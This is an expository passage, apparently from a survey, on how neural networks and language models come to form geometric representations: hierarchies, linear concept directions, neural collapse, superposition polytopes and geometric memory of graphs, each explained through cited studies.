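da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is its singular value. Growth is proportional to a because the update to each layer contains the weights of the other layer, which are tiny at first. A pattern therefore stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It is halfway there at about t = ln(s/ε)/(2s), where ε is its starting strength. Without a hidden layer, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and every pattern is halfway at t = ln 2. For ε = 0.0001, the times are:

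| Pattern | Singular value | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all items | 2.65 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Any pattern, no hidden layer | | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

A network with a hidden layer barely begins to learn the fine contrasts until it has nearly finished learning the broad one. In the meantime, it makes a mistake that nothing in its data supports. When the input is "salmon", its output for "flies" is the sum of three parts, which by the end of training are a quarter from the shared pattern, a quarter from the animal pattern, and minus a half from the contrast with the canary. The network learns the negative part last, so the output climbs to about 0.43 before it falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children believing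 that worms have bones. Without a hidden layer, the three parts grow in step and the output stays at zero.

The data determine the patterns and their singular values, and both kinds of network end up with the same map from items to properties. The separate stages come from the hidden layer and the small starting weights. The order, broad before fine, depends on both the data and this network setup. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which the members of a category are unusually different from each other. If each item had similarity 1 with itself, −0.5 with the other member of its pair and 0 with items in other pairs, the fine contrasts would have eigenvalue 1.5 and the broad one only 0.5, and the same network would learn the fine contrasts first.

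The final hidden vectors also depend on the starting weights. Different networks that start with small weights end up with nearly the same similarities between their hidden vectors, while networks that start with large weights can have different similarities even when they learn identical outputs. This is another example of selection, like the months, which form a circle but could have formed an ellipse.

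For larger trees, Saxe and colleagues use a model of evolution. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and flips sign with a small probability p along every branch down to the items. The average similarity of two items separated by n branches is (1 − 2p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, siblings have a similarity of 0.64 and cousins 0.41. The eigenvectors again correspond to the tree's branches, from broad to fine.

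### Words in WordNet

A language model is trained on text, not a table of properties, so the tree would have to come from the text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words a few links apart in WordNet appear together more often than distant ones. On average, a pair's entry in the normalized co-occurrence matrix falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the two words, as similarity does in the evolution model.

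Their theorem makes two assumptions about a full binary tree of words, with general terms like "animal" at the upper nodes. The entry for two words depends only on the number of links between them, and it is positive and strictly decreases with that number. Then:

- The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign on every word and varies only with depth in the tree.
- The other eigenvectors either vary only with depth as well, or contrast the two branches below a single node and are zero everywhere else.
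- The leading contrast at a node has an eigenvalue at least as large as the leading contrast at any node with fewer levels below it.

The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Swapping the two branches below a node changes no distances, so the matrix can't mix a contrast between those branches with any pattern that is the same on both. This splits the matrix into separate blocks, one for each node's contrasts and one for depth. The block for a taller subtree contains the block for a shorter one as its top-left corner, and enlarging a symmetric matrix this way cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

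Nava and Wyart used a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. They fitted the entries with 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links between two words. This formula gives eigenvalues of 3.47 for the pattern that all the words share, 2.71 for plants against animals, and 1.80 each for flower against tree and bird against fish. The next eigenvalue, 1.73, is for a pattern that varies only with depth. Because 1.73 is so close to 1.80, a little noise in the counts could mix the corresponding eigenvectors, so the tests compare groups of leading eigenvectors instead of single ones.

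Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of many root words. They measured how much the leading eigenvectors predicted by the exponential formula overlapped with those of the actual vectors. For both word embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, the overlap was clearly greater than after shuffling the words, which rules out the explanation that any set of vectors in so many dimensions would match the prediction equally well. They computed the word embeddings directly from the co-occurrence matrix, so that result mainly confirms that the counts themselves have a tree-like pattern. Gemma's vectors, however, came from ordinary training, and their agreement with the prediction did not depend on whitening.

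They also revisited the right angles that Park and colleagues had reported between a category's vector and the step from it to a subcategory. Vectors built from the exponential formula alone have nearly the same right angles, and the right angles disappear when subcategories are paired with the wrong parents. The comparison with wrong parents is less convincing, because a category's vector comes from the vectors of its members. Wrong parents don't share members with the subcategory, so the right angles would disappear even if they came only from averaging, as they did in the nonsense categories.

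Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry in word embeddings, and that Gemma's geometry is similar. They didn't train a language model on text with altered co-occurrences. They also left out words with several meanings, and the theorem is exact only for regular trees, while WordNet as a whole is not regular.

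### A grammar with hidden levels

In WordNet, the upper nodes are words that appear in the text. The phrases in a sentence also form a tree, but its upper nodes do not appear in the text, and a network has to infer them from the words below. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) builds an artificial version of this problem, the *random hierarchy model*.

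The model starts from a class label. Any of m rules can replace the label with a string of s symbols. Each of these symbols has its own m rules and is replaced in the same way, and so on for L levels, which gives an input of s^L symbols. The experimenters draw the rules at random, except that two symbols can never produce the same string. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are called *synonyms*. A network receives only the final s^L symbols and must predict the label.

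Take 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. Every input has 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Deep convolutional networks learned such tasks from roughly

(number of classes) × m^L

examples, which is 4,096 here. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs.

A counting argument explains the formula. Within one class, 8³ = 512 combinations of rules decide which of the 64 possible pairs appears at a given position. Each pair comes up in about 8 of these combinations, but the rules are random, so the number varies by about 1/√8, or 35%, between pairs and classes. Synonymous pairs have the same number as each other in every class, so a learner that can measure the variation can identify them. In a sample of P examples, a particular pair and class occur together about P/512 times. The random error in that count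 falls below 35% once the count exceeds 8, which happens when P exceeds 4,096. The learner can then replace each group of synonyms with one symbol, which shortens the input, and repeat the procedure.

To check whether networks do something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every pair in an input with a random synonym. They measured how far a layer's vector moved, relative to the typical distance between the vectors of two different inputs. In the second layer, this sensitivity fell from about 1 to about 0 at the same number of training examples that the network needed to learn the task. Each further layer also became insensitive to synonyms one level higher. The vectors of a trained network thus reproduce the hidden tree, and inputs that differ only in low-level synonyms have nearly the same vector.

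Two changes prevented this. In the first, the researchers chose the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, at every level. The data still had a tree structure, but deep networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The second change was to train in the lazy regime. A network with the right architecture and the original data then never generalized fully, because it couldn't build new features on top of earlier ones. A hierarchy in the data therefore appears in the representations only if it produces simple correlations and the hidden layers are free to change.

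Most of this evidence is experimental, but *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from about m^L examples, under mild conditions on the rules. The proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time and is given the correct value of s. Shallow networks are conjectured to need exponentially more examples, but this has not been proved.

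### When the architecture does not match the tree

The convolutional networks in these experiments had a built-in advantage, since their layers group symbols exactly as the grammar does. Deep fully connected networks, whose architecture doesn't encode which symbols are neighbours, also learned the task. They needed about 2^L times as many examples when s was 2, so around 33,000 instead of 4,096 in the example above.

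*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with transformers on a task closer to language modelling, in which the network predicts the last symbol from the others. Both learned in stages, using one more level of the tree at each stage, and in both the hidden vectors came to depend on the hidden symbols and much less on which synonyms stood for them. With 16 symbols per level and m = 4, the theory predicts that the part of the loss above its minimum falls as 1/P for the convolutional network and as 1/√P for the transformer, so halving it takes twice as much data for the convolutional network and four times as much for the transformer. The experiments matched the predicted rates.

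The cause seems to be weight sharing. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a rule learned in one place works everywhere. A network with the same local wiring but separate weights at each position matched the convolutional one for the first two stages and then slowed to the transformer's rate. The optimizer doesn't explain the difference, because after a delay, a transformer trained with plain SGD had the same rate as one trained with Adam.

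In real sentences, phrases also vary in length, so no fixed pattern of connections can match every tree. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let each symbol produce either two or three others. The boundaries between groups are then no longer known in advance, and the same string can have several valid trees. They again trained networks to predict the label at the root, comparing a transformer, an ordinary convolutional network and a network with separate filters for pairs and triples. For all three, the number of training examples needed grew in the same way with vocabulary size. With three levels, however, the network with separate filters needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the convolutional network was in between.

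Here the architecture changed only a constant factor, whereas in last-symbol prediction it changed the exponent. This difference may be due to the task. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues calculate that when the target is the label at the root, pooling all positions weakens the useful correlations as much as it reduces the noise, at least for the first step of training. Sharing weights would then not improve the exponent.

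A network almost has to learn the tree in these grammars, because without it the network would need an enormous number of examples. The tree may be less necessary for learning ordinary text. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

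## What the training objective and gradient descent add to linear concept directions

Many concepts, such as the gender of a noun or the language of a sentence, are more like switches than positions on a ring, a map or a tree. Changing one tends to shift a model's vectors in roughly the same direction, whatever the rest of the text is about. In word embeddings, co-occurrence counts are enough to produce these parallel shifts. But a language model predicts the next word from a whole context, and its loss and optimizer might favour parallel shifts even where the counts alone wouldn't produce them.

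### Concepts as switches

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study next-word prediction with yes-or-no concepts, much like the attributes in Korchinski and colleagues' model of word embeddings. Each token has a setting for every concept, while a context fixes some settings and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. If f is the context's final vector and g is a token's output vector, the softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between two output vectors:

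log(p(king)/p(queen)) = f·(g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose the male word is 1.5 times as likely as the female one for every such pair, in every context that leaves gender open. Then for each of these contexts, the dot product of f with king minus queen and with man minus woman is log 1.5, or about 0.41, so the two differences must be identical within the space that these context vectors span. Requiring the same ratio throughout is called *matching log-odds*, and Jiang and colleagues justify it for concepts that are independent of each other. Even for such concepts, they have to assume a little more than the data provide. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", neither "man" nor "woman" is possible in their model, so the data don't determine the ratio between them.

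The argument fails for contexts that fix gender. If only a female word can come next, "king" has probability zero and the logarithm is infinite. A softmax probability can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the output vectors of "queen" and "king" apart. The loss alone doesn't select a direction for this separation, because many would work equally well.

A two-dimensional example shows how gradient descent can align the differences between word pairs. Suppose the loss for a pair whose difference is (x, y) is e^(−x) + e^(−y), which is small when both coordinates are large. Two pairs with differences (100, 10) and (10, 100) have almost no loss, but the cosine between them is only 0.2. Gradient descent from (2, 0) and (0, 2) makes the differences more aligned, because the loss is steeper in the smaller coordinate and that coordinate grows faster. With very small steps,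 the cosine rises from 0 to 0.59 after one unit of time and 0.98 after ten.

Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified problem with two contexts, one that turns the concept on and one that turns it off. Every word pair is trained on the same two contexts, so gradient descent moves the difference between the word vectors in each pair towards the same direction. If the context vectors are trained too, and all the vectors start perpendicular to each other with suitable lengths, the difference between the context vectors also ends up in that direction.

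Without gradient descent's implicit bias, matching log-odds guarantee parallel differences only in the space of contexts that leave the concept open. If the log-odds don't match, the differences in that space can vary from pair to pair, but they stay finite. Gradient descent keeps increasing the part that separates possible words from impossible ones, so the cosine can still approach 1. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues support this. They generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, without requiring the log-odds to match, and the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern, so the effect isn't specific to plain gradient descent.

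The exact probabilities in the data therefore seem to matter little, but the choice of contexts matters. If the training contexts fix only the first concept, or the first and second together, the second concept's direction can depend on whether the first is on. In Llama 2, matching concepts were much less aligned than in the simulations.

### Exact solutions for the course of training

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves the whole course of training for a network with two concepts, shape and colour. It defines *abstraction*, α, as the cosine between the change in representation from circle to square among red objects and the same change among blue ones. If α is 1, shape has a single direction for both colours.

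Their network is linear with one hidden layer, and they assume that its output layer is always the best one for the current hidden layer. They also assume enough symmetry to write the average hidden vector of each class as

m + s·a + c·b + s·c·d,

where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the vectors m, a, b and d are perpendicular. The step from circle to square is 2(a + d) for red objects and 2(a − d) for blue ones. The vector d is an interaction between shape and colour, and it is the only thing that keeps the two steps from being parallel. If ν is the squared length of d divided by that of a, then

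α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

The inputs and the targets have ratios of their own, νₓ and ν_y. Starting from small weights, the squared lengths of a and d first grow exponentially, each at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Much later, each grows only as the square root of that product multiplied by time. The ratio ν therefore settles at √(νₓν_y), and the final abstraction is

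α(final) = (1 − √(νₓν_y))/(1 + √(νₓν_y)).

This equals 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. That is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' result, since their reduced problem involves only one concept.

Suppose each of the four classes has its own label, so that "red square" is as different from "red circle" as from "blue circle". Then ν_y is 1 and the targets have an abstraction of 0. If νₓ is 0.25, the inputs have an abstraction of 0.6. The exact solution gives the following values for a hidden layer that starts with an abstraction of 0.

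| Training time (arbitrary units) | α with tiny starting weights | α with large starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With tiny starting weights, the shape direction becomes almost perfectly consistent for a while, more so than in either the inputs or the targets. Shape initially grows four times as fast as the interaction, so it is already strong when the interaction has barely begun to grow. Large starting weights remove this peak in abstraction but don't change its final level, which the data determine. Yang and colleagues also prove that the near-perfect phase lasts longer without limit as the starting weights shrink, so someone who stops training at a fixed time might mistake it for the final state.

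Extra layers bring the final value closer to the abstraction of the targets. In the example, six hidden layers would give a final value of about 0.10. The main predictions held in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes. Abstraction peaked lower when the starting weights were larger, and it ended higher in deeper networks, as predicted when the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

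In very wide two-layer networks with ReLU, the final abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in linear networks. Yang and colleagues also prove that ReLU can't strengthen a positive abstraction at the moment it is applied, and usually weakens it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the vectors they measured. Abstraction rose for all 18 language pairs they tried, and probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average.

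None of this explains why linear directions in language models are often clearest in the middle layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theorems of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, where the vectors feed directly into the softmax. But in one 28-layer model, probes and edits for concepts such as truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Yang and colleagues' linear theory can't account for a peak in the middle layers either, because in that theory, abstraction only rises or only falls from the first layer to the last.

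How accurately a linear probe identifies a concept can also depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets with a separate label for each class, and continued long after the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. The last-layer vectors of each class shrank towards a single point. The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C classes (−0.11 for ten classes). In the final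 state, the average for cats is as far from the average for dogs as from the average for trucks. The classifier's weights also lined up with the class averages. This combined pattern is called *neural collapse*.

Almost every long context in a training text is unique, so it has exactly one next word, as a picture has one label. Language models give similar contexts similar vectors, even when their next words differ. If neural collapse applied, the vectors of contexts with different next words would all be equally far apart, however similar the contexts' meanings.

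Shorter contexts do recur with different continuations, and this could be part of the answer. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which each context can have any vector. As training continues, the scores f·g split into two parts. One reflects how often each word follows a context, and it stays finite. The other separates the words that ever follow the context from those that never do, and it grows without limit because a softmax can't give a word a probability of exactly zero. The vectors for two contexts with the same set of next words therefore end up pointing in the same direction, even if "blue" follows one context 90% of the time and the other only 10%.

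They also give a simple approximation for the dot product of two context vectors:

nⱼₖ − nⱼnₖ/V,

where nⱼ and nₖ are the numbers of different words that ever follow each context, nⱼₖ is the number that follow both, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With 100 words in the vocabulary, two contexts that each have three possible next words and share two of them get a cosine of 0.66. If they share none, it is −0.03. If every context has just one next word, the formula gives −1/(V − 1) for contexts with different next words, which is exactly the angle in neural collapse.

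A table of possible next words can reveal broad categories, as Saxe and colleagues' table of properties did. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) examined which words could follow sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is". The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

This derives the directions from the data, but training determines which statistic matters. As training continues, the frequencies of next words affect the directions less and less, until only the set of words that can follow each context matters. The theory assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, and that training brings the loss almost to its minimum. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues met both conditions with a transformer trained on simplified children's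 stories, with 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts, and its similarities looked much like the predicted ones. Large language models don't meet the first condition, because they have far more words than dimensions.

### Similar contexts before the collapse

Overlapping next words can't help when every context is unique. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this case with artificial languages. In the simplest, each of the 800 inputs had a unique number, a colour variant such as "dark red" and a shape variant such as "small circle". The correct answer was one of eight labels, and the label for red circles had no built-in relation to the label for red squares.

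They trained transformers of various sizes for 10,000 passes through the data and compared the similarity between hidden vectors with the number of attributes the inputs shared. After about 30 passes, the largest model grouped inputs by colour and shape, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. Later the groups faded and the vectors moved towards neural collapse. Larger models showed both stages more strongly, so limited capacity didn't cause the early grouping. The grouping also remained when they excluded pairs with the same label. Models trained on two other languages, one with Zipf-like categories and one with a tree-structured grammar, went through similar stages, although the collapse was less complete.

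A much simpler model, which adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length 1, did the same. Its first updates suggest why. "Dark red" appears with all four red labels, so its vector moves towards the average of their output vectors. "Light red" moves towards the same average, so inputs containing either word become similar. The early grouping therefore has a source in the data, because parts of the contexts co-occur with the labels even though each whole context is unique. The grouping disappears later because separating the labels further lowers the loss. Without the rescaling, the simple model keeps its groups to the end, so the final shape depends on this detail of the network.

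This could reconcile neural collapse with language models, which usually train on most of their text only once and may never get near the collapsed state. But Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained on the same examples thousands of times and leave open what happens when every example is new.

### How often a fact has to appear

Real models don't represent every relation linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training text. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. For each kind, they used eight examples to build one linear map, Ws + b. The map takes the subject's vector s in a middle layer (the vector for France, say) to the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. This is less strict than requiring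 a single shared shift, because W can stretch and rotate the vectors.

To test a map, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give the answer for a different subject. They counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if this worked more than 90% of the time. Relations passed this mark consistently once their subjects and answers had appeared together often enough on average:

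| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | About 4,000 |

The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for how often the answer did. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that were common enough were already linear in OLMo after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of its training.

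Some relations became linear below these thresholds. A model can also recall facts correctly without having a good linear map for them. The larger OLMo, for example, named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

Jiang and colleagues' theory has no such threshold, since its directions become parallel in the limit of long training. It might still fit these results if the model gets too few updates on rare facts to approach that limit. But Merullo and colleagues didn't change how often any fact appeared, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. Training one copy of a model on text that repeats a relation a hundred times, and another on text that repeats it ten thousand times, would test whether frequency itself is the cause.

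## Geometry with no matching correlation in the data

The circle of months and the tree of animals follow from how often words appear together. But networks also produce regular shapes when their inputs are uncorrelated, and they can place two items near each other even if those items never appear together in training. These last two results are hard to explain as copying from the data.

### More features than dimensions

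A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to distinguish far more concepts than they have dimensions. *Superposition* is a proposed explanation, in which each feature has its own direction but the directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders rely on this idea. Overlap causes errors, because reading one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. These errors are rare if most features are absent most of the time.

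Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. From the list x, the network computes a shorter vector Wx, and its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The loss is the squared difference between the output and x, with more weight on some features than others.

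The arrangement of five features in two dimensions depended on how sparse the features were. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When 80% of the values were zero, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

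The data contain no pentagon, so the explanation must involve the loss. If features are rare, usually only one is active at a time. Suppose feature i has the value 1 and the rest are 0. The output for feature i is ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ), which should be 1. The output for any other feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ), which should be 0. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the overlap between two directions adds to the loss only when it is positive. The table gives the total loss when each of the five features is active in turn, for directions of length 1, equal importance and no bias.

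| Arrangement | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, three ignored | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one ignored | 5 | 1 |
| Regular pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

In a pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.31, and two more at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.81. ReLU removes the error from the negative pair, leaving an error of about 0.19 per feature. Without ReLU, the pentagon is the worst of the three.

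Averaged over all values between 0 and 1, the pentagon's loss is 0.32 and the opposite pairs' loss is 0.33, but adding a bias widens the gap. If the network lengthens the pentagon's directions by about 10% and sets every bias to −0.2, many of the positive overlaps drop below zero, and the pentagon's loss falls to 0.09. This doesn't reduce the loss for the opposite pairs, because their only error comes from the feature they leave out.

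Ignoring a feature increases the loss less if the feature is rare. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs instead of a pentagon.

### Who chooses the shape

Larger networks produced a whole collection of such shapes. To identify them, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

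Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. For a pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655), or 2/5. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves, under an added assumption, that the features of these toy models split into groups in perpendicular subspaces and spread evenly within each group. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their setup.

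The pentagon requires sparse data, but the data don't determine which features are neighbours. Five features can go around a ring in 12 different orders, and all 12 have the same loss if the features are independent and equally common. By contrast, the order of the months around their circle is the same in any network that learns it from the same text.

The geometry also depends on the training objective. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Scherlis and colleagues with a quadratic loss, in which many features share one large block of dimensions, whereas the ReLU model would form small polytopes. In that model, sharing dimensions can help only if the ratio E[f⁴]/E[f²]² for a feature f is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and 0 otherwise, has a ratio of 1/p, so sharing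 can help only if the feature is active less than a third of the time.

A shortage of dimensions isn't always necessary either. Shi and colleagues discuss networks with enough dimensions for every feature where single units still respond to several features. Random starting weights happened to put those features on the same unit, and training kept them there. By the definition used so far, then, learning creates these shapes, although some require sparse data.

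### Replacing independence with real word counts

Features in real text are not independent. Elhage and colleagues had already tried simple correlations, using six features grouped into three pairs, with the two features in each pair always active together. In two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side when each feature was active at most 5% of the time. When features were active more often, partners began to merge into a single direction.

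In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on words from Wikipedia. The data consisted of about 1.6 million blocks of text, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs long. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a block, so the network had to compress a list of 10,000 zeros and ones into a few hundred numbers for each block.

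With real words, overlap can be useful. Suppose two words always appear together, and the network gives both the same direction with a squared length of 1/2. When they appear, each word's output gets 1/2 from itself and 1/2 from its partner, for a total of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*. In their network, the word "December" adds to the output for "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but with its usual context the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance. When the context appears without "Beatles", ReLU and a negative bias keep the output for "Beatles" near zero.

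The resulting geometry looked more like that of language models than like a set of polytopes. Words clustered by topic, and with 1,000 dimensions the months formed a circle. The circle is a case of strong inheritance, because PCA of the raw word lists, with no network, also put the months in a circle. A two-layer transformer trained to output which words had appeared so far also developed topic clusters and a circle of months.

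Weight decay favours solutions that use these correlations, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Keeping 10,000 words apart and filtering out their overlaps requires a sum of about 1 per word, or about 10,000 in total. Projecting the word lists onto their top 1,000 principal components requires only 1,000, since the squared weights of a projection add up to its number of dimensions. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, topic clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and faded with 800, but adding weight decay brought them back at 800.

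The number of dimensions can affect whether a circle appears. Prieto and colleagues made artificial data in which 12 features were correlated in a ring. A network without ReLU reproduced the ring's principal components at every size. With ReLU, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction and there was no circle, although the correlations in the data were the same. In the Wikipedia network, groups of words lost their shape at different sizes, with the months becoming perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still in order.

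A network can also arrange items meaningfully without storing them well. Words formed sensible clusters even when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. Such a word can be in the right cluster because of the words it often appears with, even though the network has little information about the word itself.

The polytopes were a correct result about independent features, but the training data had no correlations for the networks to use, so these experiments couldn't show what networks do when features are correlated. It would have been a mistake to conclude from them that networks always keep related features apart. It would also be a mistake to attribute circles to something special about language models because they never appeared in the toy networks, since the toy data lacked the relevant correlations.

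### Maps in the answers

Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on data in which no two inputs were correlated and still found maps and circles. One network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and learned which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the pairings contained no information about distance. Yet a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, explaining 98% of their variance. The network used these coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in its representations that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

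Another network learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours and arranged the numbers in circles. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions that define these circles preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them reduced accuracy to 3%.

The researchers distinguish these shapes from those that come from correlated words, because here the network needs coordinates or angles to calculate the answer. But the training targets do contain this structure, even though the inputs don't. Enough statements like "Seattle is north-west of Denver" determine roughly where the cities are, and the sums on the clock determine the order of its numbers.

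### Finding a path from single edges

A list of connections can also imply a map, even if each item concerns only two neighbours. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks would use this map. Their data came from a *graph*, a set of points (nodes) with connections (edges) between some of them.

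In a *path-star* graph, many separate arms of equal length extend from one central node. One of the graphs had 10,000 arms and about 50,000 nodes. The networks learned every edge from examples in which the input was a node and the answer was a neighbour. They also trained on paths for 75% of the arms, where the input was the outermost node and the answer was the path to it from the centre. The test used the remaining arms, whose edges the networks had learned only one at a time.

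The hard part is the first step from the centre, because it requires choosing one arm out of 10,000. After that, the network only needs to continue outwards. Both a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design, got the first step right in up to 100% of test cases, even when trained only on that step. When the edges of a small graph were given in the prompt instead, transformers did no better than chance.

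This success is surprising if the network stores edges in a lookup table. In the usual model of such an *associative memory*, every node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), all nearly perpendicular to each other. A matrix W stores the edges, so that the score for a pair,

Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v),

is high only if u and v are neighbours. Take an arm that runs from the centre through a, b and c. The table connects c to b and b to a, but gives no hint that c and a are on the same arm. The network would have to chain several lookups together, and a partly correct chain earns no credit during training. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed a transformer's embeddings at random values, which forces it to rely on something like this table, it failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

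In a *geometric memory*, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the vectors themselves reflect the graph. If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the first step is easy, because the correct neighbour of the centre is the one most similar to the outermost node. The trained networks had this structure. The vectors for the two ends of an arm were closer to each other than to those for the ends of other arms, although the two ends never appeared together as an edge.

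### Explanations that don't work

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same arrangement of nodes when they trained networks on single edges alone, so it doesn't depend on path-finding practice. It also appeared on much smaller graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes, where the similarity between two nodes fell gradually with their distance around the ring. They checked the similarities of all pairs directly, because some plotting methods can add global structure that isn't in the representations.

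Limited capacity doesn't explain the geometry either. When the researchers froze the embeddings and trained only one layer on the small graphs, the networks learned all the edges as a lookup table. The geometry could also form without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so it doesn't require a penalty on complexity.

The geometry isn't easier to find than the lookup table. A wide network with frozen embeddings learned the table in two steps of gradient descent, whereas the geometry took about 200. The comparison is a little uneven, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometry to form. But it at least shows that gradient descent avoids the table for some reason other than difficulty in reaching it.

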